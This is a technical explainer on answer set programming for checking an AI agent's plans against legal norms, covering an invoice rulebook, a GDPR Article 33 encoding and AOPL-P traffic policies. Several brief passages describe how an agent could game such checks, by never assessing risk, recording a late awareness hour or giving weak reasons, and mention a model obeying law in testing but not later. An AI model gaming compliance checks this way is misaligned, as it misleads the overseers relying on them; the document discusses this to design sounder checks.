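# Checking an AI agent's planned actions against legal norms with answer set programming

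## Norms, plans and answer set programming

Answer set programming (ASP) is a form of logic programming. A user writes facts and rules, and a program called a solver works out which sets of conclusions, called answer sets, they support. In *Answer Set Programming*, Lifschitz (2019) dates the method to the turn of the century and counts clingo among its most efficient and widely used solvers. Planning was an early use of ASP. It is also used in law because it handles rules with exceptions well, and most legal rules have exceptions.

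A compliance check on a plan takes three inputs: the starting state, the list of planned actions, and an encoded set of norms, which are rules that make an action or state obligatory, forbidden or permitted. It returns the clauses that the plan would break and the steps at which it would break them. Suppose clause 3 of an office rulebook forbids paying an invoice that lacks a manager's approval, and an assistant plans five actions, the last of which pays such an invoice. The check should return "clause 3, step 4", counting from zero. If the assistant is an AI agent, meaning a language model that acts through tool calls (structured requests to outside functions such as email or a payment system), a component called a gate can run the check first and refuse the request.

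### Law-following AI

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest legal argument for agents that refuse illegal actions. An agent that is loyal to its user and weighs legal penalties like any other disadvantage will break the law whenever the benefits are greater. The article calls such agents "AI henchmen". It proposes designing agents to refuse illegal actions, at least in high-stakes settings and above all in government, where immunity doctrines weaken lawsuits brought after the fact. Government deployers would have to show that an agent follows the law before running it. The article opposes translating statutes into code, however, because older proposals to do so assumed that computers could not read law, and frontier models can. It therefore supports the aim of a pre-execution check but argues against the method that ASP offers.

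*The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) accepts that an AI agent could bear legal duties without being a legal person, but finds no technical reason why obedience to law should be easier to instil in a model than good values. A model may obey the law during testing and break it later. A rule check outside the model has the advantage of not depending on what the model has learned. The paper also warns about agents that satisfy the letter of a law but defeat its purpose. A formal encoding is poorly suited to preventing this because it captures only the letter. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) treats law as a minimum standard for behaviour and leaves open whether compliance should come with formal guarantees or only probabilistic ones. ASP can give formal guarantees about the encoding, but these extend to the statute only if the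 encoding is correct. Even a correct encoding may be unwelcome, because people often resent perfect enforcement of laws they approve of, as *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) notes.

O'Keefe (2025) points out in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* that present law puts duties on persons, so strictly speaking there is no law for an AI agent to break. As one way around this, Kolt and colleagues suggest holding the agent to the rules that would apply if a human took the same action. Encoding a rulebook for agents more or less requires this assumption.

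### From citizenship to contracts

Legal rules ran as programs well before ASP existed. In *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986) translated a large part of the 1981 Act into rules for an extended version of Prolog. Most rules had the form "x is a British citizen if x was born in the U.K. and ...". The field still faces two of their difficulties. The Act treats an abandoned newborn as the child of a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown", and they wrote this as a condition that succeeds when the program fails to prove the contrary. The Act also uses phrases such as "good character" without defining them. They let the program assume that such phrases applied and return a qualified answer, such as that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character.

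A third difficulty was that subsection 1(3) gives certain children a right to register if they are not already citizens under subsections 1(1) or 1(2). The program therefore had to record the subsection under which somebody acquired citizenship and the date, as well as the fact that they were a citizen. This record turned out to be useful, because replacing "acquires citizenship under" with "breaks" gives nearly the same output as a modern compliance check.

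The Nationality Act mostly defines a status. Modelling conduct over time takes more machinery, which researchers on multi-agent systems built in ASP as "institutions", models of the rules that govern the participants in a setting. *Legal Modelling and Reasoning using Institutions* (De Vos, Padget and Satoh, 2011) applies this approach to a case in Japanese contract law. A buyer pays a million yen for a piece of jewellery, the seller fails to hand it over, and the buyer sets a second deadline, then cancels when that passes too. The question is whether the cancellation is valid. The paper's language, InstAL, compiles to ASP and represents the seller's duty as a term with three slots: the event that is due, the deadline, and a named violation event that occurs if the deadline comes first. InstAL also separates permission from power. An act without permission still has its legal effect but counts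 as a violation, whereas an act without power, such as a minor's signature, changes nothing in the legal model.

### A small program

This complete ASP program concerns two invoices:

```
invoice(a).
invoice(b).
disputed(b).
payable(X) :- invoice(X), not disputed(X).
{ pay(X) } :- payable(X).
```

The first three lines are facts. The fourth is a rule, in which `:-` means "if", a comma means "and", and a capital letter marks a variable. Under this rule, X is payable if X is an invoice and the program cannot derive that X is disputed. The braces in the last line make it a choice rule, which leaves open whether anybody pays.

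An answer set system grounds a program before solving it, replacing the variables with all the relevant objects. Here each rule has at most two ground copies. A rule with three variables that each range over a hundred objects can have a million, and large programs often become too large to handle at this stage.

A set of atoms is an answer set if it satisfies all the ground rules whose conditions hold in it and no smaller subset satisfies those same rules. Every atom in an answer set therefore needs a rule that supports it. `payable(b)` is in no answer set because the dispute blocks the only rule that could derive it. For a choice rule, including the atom and leaving it out both count as supported. The program has two answer sets. Both contain the three facts and `payable(a)`, and one also contains `pay(a)`.

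The word `not` is default negation, which succeeds when the negated statement cannot be proved. Strong negation, written with a minus sign, succeeds only when the statement is proved false. If the fourth line used `-disputed(X)` instead of `not disputed(X)`, neither invoice would be payable, because no fact establishes that invoice a is undisputed. Whoever encodes a norm has to choose between the two at every condition, and the choice determines whether missing information counts for or against the action.

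A rule with nothing before the `:-` is a hard constraint. It discards every answer set in which its condition holds:

```
:- payable(X), not pay(X).
```

With this line added, only the answer set that pays invoice a survives. The softer version sets a price:

```
#minimize { 1,X : payable(X), not pay(X) }.
```

Each payable invoice left unpaid now adds a penalty of one point, and the solver looks for the answer set with the lowest total penalty. ASP programmers often write this as a weak constraint, which begins with `:~`, and they can put penalties on different levels so that the solver minimises the more important ones first. If payment is made impossible by adding `:- pay(a).` to the program, the hard constraint leaves no answer set, while the weak one still allows an answer set with a penalty of one point.

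### Writing down a plan

A plan needs time. The usual encoding, which Son, Pontelli and colleagues (2022), in *Answer Set Planning*, set out in full, numbers the time steps and uses three main predicates: `occ(A,T)` for "action A occurs at step T", `holds(F,T)` for "fluent F is true at step T" and `possible(A,T)` for "action A is executable at step T". A fluent is a property of the world that actions can change. The assistant's five-step plan can do without `possible`, because the assistant is able to take any of these actions at any time:

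```
time(0..5).

occ(approve(a),0).   occ(approve(b),1).   occ(revoke(b),2).
occ(pay(a),3).       occ(pay(b),4).

holds(approved(X),T+1)  :- occ(approve(X),T).
-holds(approved(X),T+1) :- occ(revoke(X),T).
holds(paid(X),T+1)      :- occ(pay(X),T).

holds(F,T+1) :- holds(F,T), not -holds(F,T+1), time(T+1).
```

For simplicity the assistant can record and revoke the manager's approval itself. No invoice has approval at the start, so the starting state needs no facts; otherwise it would be a list of `holds` facts for step 0. The next three rules give the effects of the actions. The last rule is inertia: whatever is true stays true unless something makes it false. (Son and colleagues add a twin rule for false fluents, which this example can do without because it treats anything unproved as false.)

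The solver derives that approval for invoice a becomes true at step 1 and persists by inertia, so the payment at step 3 has the required approval. Approval for invoice b becomes true at step 2 but no longer holds by step 3, so the payment at step 4 is unapproved. A checker that only searched the plan for an earlier `approve(b)` would have accepted this payment.

A trajectory is an alternating sequence of states and actions. In planning, a choice rule picks one action for each step, and constraints eliminate the sequences that miss the goal. Son and colleagues prove that the answer sets then correspond exactly to the trajectories that reach the goal. Checking a plan is easier because its actions are given as facts, which here leaves a single answer set.

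### Kinds of norm

An obligation requires something, and a prohibition is an obligation to refrain. An action may be permitted because no rule forbids it or because a rule expressly allows it. Cabalar and Moar's *deolingo*, which adds these notions to clingo, distinguishes the two senses of permission. It also distinguishes a violated obligation, where the required thing is provably false, from one that is merely unfulfilled, where nothing yet shows it to be true. This distinction matters for plans because a duty to pay within thirty days is unfulfilled but not violated if the payment hasn't been made by day five.

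A defeasible rule holds normally, unless an exception or a stronger rule overrides it. The standard way to write one in ASP is to add a condition such as `not exempt(X)`. *Controlled Natural Languages and Default Reasoning* (2019) separates weak exceptions, which only stop the rule from applying, from strong ones, which establish the opposite conclusion. If electricity bills were a weak exception to clause 3, the prohibition would not apply to them, whereas a strong exception would also establish that paying them is permitted.

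A contrary-to-duty obligation arises when someone breaks another duty. For example, a rule might require anyone who pays without approval to report it the same day. Standard deontic logic, the best-known formal logic of obligation, handles such obligations badly. This problem comes up again with the taxi agent.

### Constraint or violation atom

There are two obvious ways to add clause 3 to the plan. One is a hard constraint:

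```
:- occ(pay(X),T), not holds(approved(X),T).
```

The solver now prints "UNSATISFIABLE". The constraint discarded the plan's only answer set, so nothing is left to inspect. The same message can have causes other than a broken norm. In the encoding of Son and colleagues, hard constraints also rule out actions whose preconditions fail and plans that miss their goal. A mistake in the encoding could also produce the message.

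The other way puts a conclusion in front of the same condition:

```
violated(clause3,T) :- occ(pay(X),T), not holds(approved(X),T).
```

The solver keeps the answer set, which contains `violated(clause3,4)`. This is a violation atom, a derived fact that identifies the clause and the step. With one such rule for each of ten clauses, a single run lists every breach.

The constraint reading nevertheless has a respectable history. Kowalski's *The Treatment of Negation in Logic Programs for Representing Legislation* (1989) considers a provision of the Nationality Act under which the minister shall not deprive a person of citizenship unless satisfied that this serves the public good. If the program contained the ordinary rule "if the minister deprives someone, the minister is satisfied", it would infer from any deprivation that the minister was satisfied, and no minister could ever break the provision.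 Kowalski therefore read the prohibition as an integrity constraint, so that a breach produces an inconsistency, which the program avoids by withholding the deprivation. This approach suits a program that decides what to do much better than one that reports on somebody else's plan.

Encoding a norm as a hard constraint also ignores the fact that norms can be violated. Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023), in *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, give this as a main difference between norms and other constraints. If a hard constraint removes every answer set with an unapproved payment, the duty to report such a payment can never arise. A planner can still combine hard constraints with violation atoms by deriving the atoms first and then adding `:- violated(clause3,T).` when it should return only plans that do not violate that clause.

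### When to check

A designer can check a draft rulebook before there is any plan, by having the solver search for sequences of actions that lead to a bad outcome, such as two duties that nobody can fulfil together. De Vos and colleagues use their models this way to explore the reachable states exhaustively. This takes more computation than checking a given plan. Corapi, Russo and colleagues (2011), who use models of the same family, report in *Normative Design using Inductive Learning* that when every event is specified, there is exactly one answer set and the time to compute it grows linearly with the number of steps. When events are missing, the problem is NP-complete, so the worst cases may take time exponential in the number of missing events.

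A proposed plan specifies every step, so checking all of it takes little computation, and the check flags the prohibited payment at step 4 before the agent runs step 0. However, the check relies on predictions. If the manager withdraws approval for invoice a halfway through execution, a plan that passed the check no longer complies.

Checking again before each step deals with that, provided somebody feeds the solver the current facts. De Vos and colleagues mention a model that agents query while they run, and Hatschka and colleagues filter the moves of a Pac-Man player in a similar way. But checking only the next action can miss problems that arise later. An agent could spend the last of its budget on a permitted purchase the day before a tax payment falls due, and no step would look wrong until the money was gone. Checking further ahead would catch this, but the computation needed grows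 quickly once outcomes are uncertain.

After the agent has acted, the record is complete and the deadlines have passed, so an unfulfilled duty can count as a violation. An auditor or a court may need that finding, but it comes too late to stop a payment.

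## One GDPR clause encoded and run against three plans

Clause 3 of the office rulebook prohibits an action, whereas a duty requires one, so a plan breaks a duty by leaving the required action out. Often this is certain only once a deadline has passed. Article 33(1) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is a convenient example because its two sentences contain a deadline, an exception and a further duty for anybody who is late. It concerns personal data breaches, such as the theft of a customer database, and binds the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. If a company's AI agent handles the incident, the duty still falls on the company, so a violation atom here means that the agent's plan would cause the company to violate the article.

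### The text and its two vague words

Under the clause, as given in GDPR.eu's *Notification of a personal data breach to the supervisory authority*, the controller must notify the national data protection authority "without undue delay and, where feasible, not later than 72 hours" after becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is "unlikely to result in a risk" to people's rights and freedoms. A notification made after the 72 hours must include reasons for the delay.

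The first sentence contains two time limits, "without undue delay" and 72 hours. Notice given at hour 60 meets the 72-hour limit but may still be unduly delayed if, for example, the controller had everything it needed by hour 5. Under Recital 87, in the regulation's preamble, whether a delay is undue depends on how serious the breach is and how it affects the people involved.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings the national authorities together, provides interpretations of "aware" and "risk". Under its *Guidelines 9/2022*, a controller is aware once it has a reasonable degree of certainty that a security incident has compromised personal data. It may investigate briefly before that point without starting the notification period. One of the Board's examples of assessing risk is a stolen USB stick holding an encrypted archive. The company may not have to notify if the encryption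 is strong, the key is safe and it has a backup, but it must notify if the key leaks later.

### The clause in ten rules

The program below handles a single breach, so its predicates need no argument for it. Each time step is one hour. `occ(notify,T)` means the plan sends the notice at hour T, and `end(E)` means the plan stops at hour E.

```
% The duty starts on awareness, unless risk is unlikely.
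% D is the deadline.
duty(D) :- aware(H), D = H+72, not risk_unlikely.

% Does the plan send notice at all? By the deadline?
sent    :- occ(notify,T).
timely  :- duty(D), occ(notify,T), T <= D.

% The plan runs past the deadline without timely notice.
late(D) :- duty(D), not timely, end(E), E > D.

% First sentence: 72 hours, "where feasible".
violated(deadline,D)    :- late(D), not infeasible.

% First sentence: "without undue delay".
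violated(undue_delay,T) :- duty(D), undue(T).

% Second sentence: late notice needs reasons.
violated(reasons,T) :- late(D), occ(notify,T), not reasons_given.

% The verdict.
violates :- violated(C,T).
pending  :- duty(D), not sent, not violates.
complies :- not violates, not pending.
```

Someone else might encode two of these rules differently. The deadline rule assumes that notice within 72 hours was feasible unless somebody has recorded that it wasn't. The reasons rule depends on `late(D)` rather than `violated(deadline,D)` because the clause's second sentence covers every late notice, including one that nobody could have sent sooner. When the lateness does violate the first sentence, the duty to give reasons is a contrary-to-duty obligation, so the program records the missed deadline as a violation atom instead of ruling it out with a hard constraint.

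### Running the plans

Every run starts with the fact `aware(0)`. In the first plan, the agent sends the notice at hour 60 and stops. Nothing establishes `risk_unlikely`, so the first rule derives `duty(72)`. Sixty is less than 72, so `timely` follows, which blocks `late(72)` and the deadline and reasons violations that depend on it. Nobody has recorded an undue delay. With no violation and nothing outstanding, the solver derives `complies`.

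The second plan sends the notice at hour 90. Its verdict depends on what else the record contains, so the table gives it four rows:

| Plan | Facts added to `aware(0)` | Atoms derived |
|---|---|---|
| Notice at hour 60 | `occ(notify,60)`, `end(60)` | `duty(72)`, `sent`, `timely`, `complies` |
| Notice at hour 90, no reasons | `occ(notify,90)`, `end(90)` | `duty(72)`, `sent`, `late(72)`, `violated(deadline,72)`, `violated(reasons,90)`, `violates` |
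| Notice at hour 90, with reasons | the same, and `reasons_given` | `duty(72)`, `sent`, `late(72)`, `violated(deadline,72)`, `violates` |
| Notice at hour 90, earlier notice not feasible, no reasons | `occ(notify,90)`, `end(90)`, `infeasible` | `duty(72)`, `sent`, `late(72)`, `violated(reasons,90)`, `violates` |
| Notice at hour 90, earlier notice not feasible, with reasons | the same, and `reasons_given` | `duty(72)`, `sent`, `late(72)`, `complies` |
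| No notice, plan stops at hour 40 | `end(40)` | `duty(72)`, `pending` |

Giving reasons removes one violation and leaves the other. The encoding should not include the rule `infeasible :- reasons_given.`, even though the reasons presumably explain why earlier notice was impossible. With that rule, an agent could excuse any delay by including a reason in the notice, however weak. The clause requires reasons so that the authority can judge the delay, and the rule would inadvertently settle that judgement in advance.

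The company can run this check at hour 1, as soon as the agent has drawn up its plan. It then learns, 71 hours before the deadline, that the plan would miss it, and can fix the plan by scheduling the notice earlier.

### Neither kept nor broken

By hour 40, the last plan has neither violated the clause nor fulfilled it. A checker that could return only "violates" or "complies" would be wrong either way. If it returned "violates", it would reject every plan shorter than three days that lacked the notice, including a sensible one that spends 40 hours finding out whose data the thief took. If it returned "complies", the agent could stop there with no notice scheduled, and nobody would have a reason to check the plan again.

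This is why there is a third verdict, `pending`, which applies Cabalar and Moar's distinction between an unfulfilled obligation and a violated one to a whole plan. A pending duty can end when the agent sends the notice or the deadline passes. It can also end if somebody establishes that the risk is unlikely, because the agent then no longer has to send the notice.

When `infeasible` is recorded, a plan that runs to hour 100 without notice gives `late(72)` and `pending`, but no violation. This is a fair reading of the clause, which excuses lateness where the deadline was not feasible but does not excuse never notifying. From hour 72 onwards, only a finding of undue delay can make that plan a violation.

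A gate handles pending duties poorly because it acts only when the agent requests a tool call. It can refuse a payment, but an agent that fails to send a notice makes no request to refuse. The gate could block all other actions until the notice goes out, but this might also block work that limits the damage, such as resetting passwords. Storing the duty with its deadline and rerunning the check on a timer seems more practical. If the company reruns the check at hour 70 and the agent's current plan runs to hour 80 without a notice, the solver derives `violated(deadline,72)` two hours before the deadline.

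The program doesn't account for how long a notice takes to prepare. At hour 70, two hours before the deadline, it would still return `pending` for a plan that stops at hour 71, even if the notice takes six hours to prepare and can no longer be ready in time.

### Who supplies the facts

The solver derives the duty, the lateness and the verdict. Somebody else has to supply the seven kinds of fact that it starts from:

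| Predicate | Meaning | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| `end(E)` | The plan stops at hour E | Clock reading |
| `occ(notify,T)` | The plan sends the notice at hour T | Record |
| `reasons_given` | The notice includes reasons for the delay | Record |
| `aware(H)` | The controller became aware at hour H | Judgement |
| `risk_unlikely` | The breach is unlikely to result in a risk | Judgement |
| `infeasible` | Notice within 72 hours was not feasible | Judgement |
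| `undue(T)` | By hour T the delay had become undue | Judgement |

Four of the seven are judgements, and any of them can change the verdict. When the EDPB consulted on its guidelines, Tavares, in *Comments on Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR*, called "aware" "a bit vague" and asked what evidence a controller should keep of when it became aware. His example was an employee who reports a slow computer, which turns out to be sending data to an intruder. If the employee complains at hour 0, the technicians find the intruder at hour 20 and the company gives notice at hour 90, the notice is late when counted from the complaint. If the company instead records `aware(20)`, the solver derives `duty(92)` and the same notice is on time. The EDPB's reading favours the later hour if the technicians investigated the complaint promptly. But a company could also record a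 late hour just to gain time, and the solver could not detect that.

Article 33(4) narrows the feasibility excuse by letting the controller send information in phases. A company that does not yet know how many customers the breach affects can usually still send a first notice, so an agent that records `infeasible` because its investigation is incomplete has probably misjudged feasibility.

The records and the clock reading are easier, but they still require some legal interpretation. `reasons_given` is a record only if it means that the notice has some text in the right field. Whether that text amounts to a reason is again a judgement. As for the clock, EU Regulation 1182/71 on time limits excludes the hour in which the triggering event happened and requires a period of two days or more to include at least two working days. If that requirement applies to the 72 hours, a company that discovers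 a breach on a Friday evening may have longer than `H+72` allows. The program's simple addition errs on the early side, which is safer for a company that wants to comply.

So a lawyer, or a language model standing in for one, first makes the four judgements, and the solver can then do the arithmetic and combine the conditions. This is manageable for one clause, but studies that translate whole statutes involve many more vague terms of the same kind.

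### When nobody has assessed the risk

None of the runs so far included a fact about risk. The duty arose in all of them anyway, because `not risk_unlikely` succeeds whenever the solver cannot derive `risk_unlikely`. To see the effect on the verdict, take a company that never notifies:

```
aware(0).   end(100).
```

The solver derives `violated(deadline,72)`. Add the fact `risk_unlikely.` and the duty disappears, leaving `complies`. A missing assessment therefore counts against the company.

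This agrees with the law. Recital 85 requires notice unless the controller can demonstrate that a risk is unlikely. The burden of proof is therefore on the controller, and a company with no assessment on file cannot meet it. The guide *Notification to the Supervisory Authority (Article 33 GDPR)* also treats notification as the rule and unlikely risk as the exception, and adds that the controller must document the breach whether or not it notifies.

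Now suppose that an encoder turns the exception into a condition:

```
duty(D) :- aware(H), D = H+72, risk_likely.
```

After this change, the solver cannot derive `risk_likely` from the same two facts, so it derives no duty and returns `complies`, even though the change sounds like a harmless rewording in English. An agent could therefore pass this check by never assessing the risk. Replacing `not risk_unlikely` with the strongly negated `-risk_unlikely` has the same effect, because it also requires a fact that nobody has supplied.

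The two versions can differ even when the assessment is complete, because a risk of middling probability may be neither likely nor unlikely. In that case the clause requires the company to notify, since the exception does not apply, but the rewritten rule does not require it.

Keeping the exception as the clause has it gives the right default, but the output still does not show whether somebody assessed the risk and found it real or nobody looked. One more rule makes the gap visible:

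```
unassessed :- aware(H), not risk_unlikely, not -risk_unlikely.
```

This atom appears when the record doesn't show whether the risk is unlikely. The company can then ask somebody to decide this before it relies on the verdict.

The choice rule `{ risk_unlikely }.` instead leaves the question open, so that the solver produces an answer set for each possibility. The plan with notice at hour 60 complies in both, so it can be approved without deciding whether a risk is unlikely. The plan that never notifies complies in one and violates the clause in the other, so its compliance depends on the risk assessment. The British Nationality Act program gave similarly qualified answers. If `infeasible` is left open as well, the plan that gives notice at hour 90 with reasons has four answer sets and violates the clause only in the one where the risk is not unlikely and earlier notice was feasible.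 However, each open judgement can double the number of answer sets, so a rulebook with thirty of them could produce about a billion.

A missing fact can count for or against the company, depending on the predicate. Without `infeasible` or `reasons_given`, a late notice produces a violation. Without `undue(T)`, the program treats the delay as acceptable. Without `aware(H)`, there is no duty to notify and every plan complies. This last omission is the most damaging and the easiest to make. Whoever encodes the clause has to choose a default for each predicate separately, and the clause's grammar helps with only some of them.

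### An amendment that would reverse the default

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments proposed in November 2025, would make much the same switch in the law itself. LexBlog (2025) sets the two wordings side by side. The GDPR now requires notice to the authority unless a risk is unlikely, while the proposal requires it only for a breach "likely to result in a high risk", and extends the deadline from 72 hours to 96. The first rule of the program would become:

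```
duty(D) :- aware(H), D = H+96, high_risk.
```

Notice at hour 90 would then be on time. More importantly for a checker, the program would no longer derive a duty from a breach that nobody had assessed.

Member state governments have been revising the proposal through the Council of the EU. The Council's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a compromise draft from May, restores the 72-hour deadline but keeps the high-risk condition. It would also have the EDPB prepare a list of circumstances in which a high risk is likely. Such a list could replace part of the judgement with a lookup, at least for breaches that clearly match an entry.

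The change to Article 33 has not become law. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, but talks between the institutions cannot start until the European Parliament also has a position (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, expected that in February 2027 and noted that only the part of the package on AI rules was already in force. The date may slip. Parliament has paused its negotiations because of divisions within its largest political group, according to *Digital Omnibus*, a December 2026 report from the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv.

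If the amendment passes, updating the program will take one line. Whoever makes the change should also add a rule that delays the plan while `high_risk` is unassessed, because the missing assessment will no longer trigger the duty by itself.

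## Traffic rules in AOPL-P: finding which rule a plan breaks

The GDPR program covers one clause, so its writer can settle by hand how the exception affects the duty. In a longer rulebook, rules override one another, and it is hard to see which ones apply at a given step. Gelfond and Lobo (2008), in *Authorization and Obligation Policies in Dynamic Systems*, designed the Authorization and Obligation Policy Language (AOPL) for such rulebooks. An AOPL policy is a set of norms for one agent in a changing environment, and a translation into ASP defines its meaning.

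*Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* (Tummala and Inclezan, 2025) adds penalties to AOPL to create AOPL-P. The program plans a route for a self-driving car through a small town and lists every traffic rule the route breaks. The output resembles the earlier "clause 3, step 4", but also includes penalty points for each breach.

### Permissions, duties and overrides

AOPL has two main predicates. `permitted(e)` means that the agent may perform action e. `obl(e)` means that it must perform e, and `obl(-e)` means that it must refrain from e. Either predicate can be negated, and `if` can introduce a condition.

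A statement is strict unless it contains the word `normally`, which makes it defeasible. Strict statements beat any defeasible statement that contradicts them. Between two defeasible statements, the policy's author can state a preference. Gelfond and Lobo's own example is about military officers:

```
d1(C,M): normally -permitted(assume_comm(C,M)) if authorized(C,M)
d2(C,M): normally  permitted(assume_comm(C,M)) if colonel(C)
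prefer(d2(C,M), d1(C,M))
```

Officers may not command a mission they authorised, but colonels may. If both statements were strict, a colonel who had authorised a mission would be both permitted and forbidden to command it, and the program would have no answer set. A policy is consistent if the program has at least one answer set in every state, and categorical if it has exactly one. Without the `prefer` line, the policy would be consistent but not categorical, because in the colonel's case one answer set would contain the permission and another the prohibition.

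The original English sentences contradict each other, and Gelfond and Lobo resolved this by assuming that both were defeasible. Inclezan (2023), in *An ASP Framework for the Refinement of Authorization and Obligation Policies*, objects that this leaves the decision to an encoder who may know the subject less well than the policy's author. Inclezan's program instead reports the two conflicting sentences to the author. It also looks for modality conflicts, in which a policy obliges an agent to do something that it does not permit. This happens when a superior orders an officer to command a mission that the officer authorised and is therefore not permitted to command. AOPL allows such conflicts because it has no built-in link between permissions and obligations.

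### Actions the policy does not mention

An action is strongly compliant if `permitted(e)` is in every answer set of the translated policy, and non-compliant if `-permitted(e)` is. If neither appears in any answer set, the action is underspecified. Under a categorical policy, each individual action falls into exactly one of these classes. Two actions performed at once may fit none of them, for example if the policy permits one and prohibits the other. Duties have no underspecified class, because the agent either does what it must at that step or doesn't.

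A gate has to do something with underspecified actions, and either choice has a cost. Inclezan, Harders and Tummala, in *A Framework for Defining Behavior Modes in Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents*, tested five "behaviour modes", which are different attitudes to compliance that a controller can give an agent:

| Mode | Plans it accepts | What it looks for first |
|---|---|---|
| Paranoid | Only expressly permitted actions | Shortest plan |
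| Cautious | No prohibited actions | Largest share of expressly permitted actions |
| Pragmatic | No prohibited actions | Shortest plan |
| Lazy | Any plan that meets its duties | Smallest share of prohibited actions |
| Non-conforming | Any plan | Shortest plan |

The paranoid agent found no plan in any of eleven traffic scenarios. Traffic rules mostly list what drivers must not do, so almost any journey includes an action that no rule expressly permits. A gate that required express permission would have the same problem with most rulebooks. In one scenario set in a building with locked doors, the cautious agent took ten steps where the pragmatic agent took four. It made a detour to unlock a door because the policy expressly permitted unlocking it. Allowing underspecified actions avoids both problems, but the gate then also allows any action that the policy's author forgot to prohibit.

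### From a speed limit to a penalty

Tummala and Inclezan's town has fourteen locations, and its policy has eleven rules. Rule 1 forbids driving more than 5 mph over a speed limit below 55 mph. The penalty is one point for an excess under 10 mph, two points for 10 to 19 mph and three for 20 mph or more. Rule 3 forbids entering a "Do not enter" road, with a penalty of three points. Other rules cover stop signs, red lights, stopped school buses and crossing pedestrians. Rule 7 normally permits driving through a green light, and rule 10 gives rule 1 priority over it.

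Rule 1 describes what people tolerate, so a car doing 20 mph in a 15-mph street incurs no penalty. In AOPL-P it reads:

```
r1(L1,L2,S,M): normally -permitted(drive(L1,L2,S))
               if speed_limit(L1,L2,M), S > M+5, M < 55
```

L1 and L2 are the ends of a road, S is the car's speed and M is the speed limit. In the original language, only defeasible rules had labels. AOPL-P also requires labels on strict prohibitions and obligations, since the output has to identify any that an agent breaks.

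A Python program translates the policy into ASP. Somebody still has to write the AOPL-P statements, but after that the process is automatic. For a car driving at 45 mph on the road from location 6 to location 8, where the limit is 15 mph, grounding produces these facts among others:

```
type(r1(6,8,45,15), defeasible).
head(r1(6,8,45,15), neg(permitted(drive(6,8,45)))).
mbr(b(r1(6,8,45,15)), speed_limit(6,8,15)).
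mbr(b(r1(6,8,45,15)), gt(45,20)).
mbr(b(r1(6,8,45,15)), lt(15,55)).
penalty(r1(6,8,45,15), 3).
```

`head` gives the rule's conclusion, `b` stands for its condition and `mbr` lists the condition's members. Solvers do not accept a comparison such as `45 > 20` inside another term, so the translator writes `gt(45,20)`.

Rules are now objects that other rules can refer to, and the same few lines decide which of them apply under any policy. In the notation of the invoice plan, the main ones are:

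```
holds(R,T) :- type(R,strict), holds(b(R),T).
holds(R,T) :- type(R,defeasible), holds(b(R),T),
              opp(R,O), not holds(O,T), not holds(ab(R),T).
holds(ab(R2),T) :- prefer(R1,R2), holds(b(R1),T).
holds(H,T) :- holds(R,T), head(R,H).
```

A strict rule applies at step T if its condition is true at T. A defeasible rule applies if, in addition, the opposite conclusion, `O`, is absent and no rule preferred to it has a true condition. Suppose the light at the junction is green and the car is speeding. The conditions of rules 1 and 7 are both true, but rule 1 is preferred, which makes rule 7 "abnormal", written `ab`, so only rule 1 applies.

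Leaving out that preference would cause a bigger problem here than in the colonel example. The program would have one answer set in which rule 1 applies and another in which rule 7 applies. Since the planner minimises penalties, it would pick the answer set with the permission, and speeding through a green light would carry no penalty. Tummala and Inclezan guarantee an optimal plan only for policies that are consistent and categorical, so it makes sense to run Inclezan's checks on a policy before planning with it.

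The 2025 translation treats a condition as true unless one of its members is provably false, whereas Inclezan's 2023 version required every member to be provably true. The two agree if the state is complete, as AOPL assumes, but can differ when information is missing. If nobody has recorded whether pedestrians are crossing, the 2025 version imposes the duty to stop, while the 2023 version does not. If nobody has recorded the colour of a light, the 2025 version also grants the permission that goes with green.

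Three more rules turn an applicable norm into a penalty:

```
add_penalty(R,P,T) :- holds(R,T), head(R,neg(permitted(A))),
                      occ(A,T), penalty(R,P).
add_penalty(R,P,T) :- holds(R,T), head(R,obl(A)), action(A),
                      not occ(A,T), penalty(R,P).
add_penalty(R,P,T) :- holds(R,T), head(R,obl(neg(A))),
                      occ(A,T), penalty(R,P).
```

The violations covered are doing what is not permitted, failing to do what is obligatory, and doing what the agent must refrain from. `add_penalty` is a violation atom that also includes a penalty. Tummala and Inclezan say that the broken rules would be difficult to identify if the policy consisted of weak constraints. That is true of bare weak constraints, but the invoice program identified clause 3 without AOPL. The language's advantages over plain ASP are the priorities between rules and the checks on the policy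 itself.

### From location 6 to location 10

In one of the article's examples, the car starts at location 6 and has to reach location 10. Location 8 has a "Do not enter" sign, and at step 3 a school bus stands between locations 14 and 13. Each drive, whatever the length of the road, takes 5 time units above 55 mph, 10 from 36 to 55 mph and 15 at lower speeds. A stop takes 2 units.

A controller adds either the fact `emergency` or the fact `non_emergency`. An agent in emergency mode minimises time first and uses penalty points to choose between equally fast plans. It picks this one:

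| Step | Action | Limit (mph) | Rules broken | Points | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Drive from 6 to 8 at 45 mph | 15 | 3 and 1 | 6 | 10 |
| 1 | Drive from 8 to 7 at 85 mph | 45 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | Drive from 7 to 9 at 45 mph | 15 | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| 3 | Drive from 9 to 10 at 85 mph | 25 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

The total is 15 points and 30 time units. At step 0 the solver derives `add_penalty(r3(6,8,45),3,0)` for the no-entry road and `add_penalty(r1(6,8,45,15),3,0)` for the speed. An earlier framework by Harders and Inclezan would have counted this step as a single non-compliant action.

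The `non_emergency` setting reverses the priorities. The agent takes a detour through locations 11, 12, 14 and 13, keeps its speed within the policy and waits at location 14 for the school bus. This plan incurs no penalty points and takes 67 time units.

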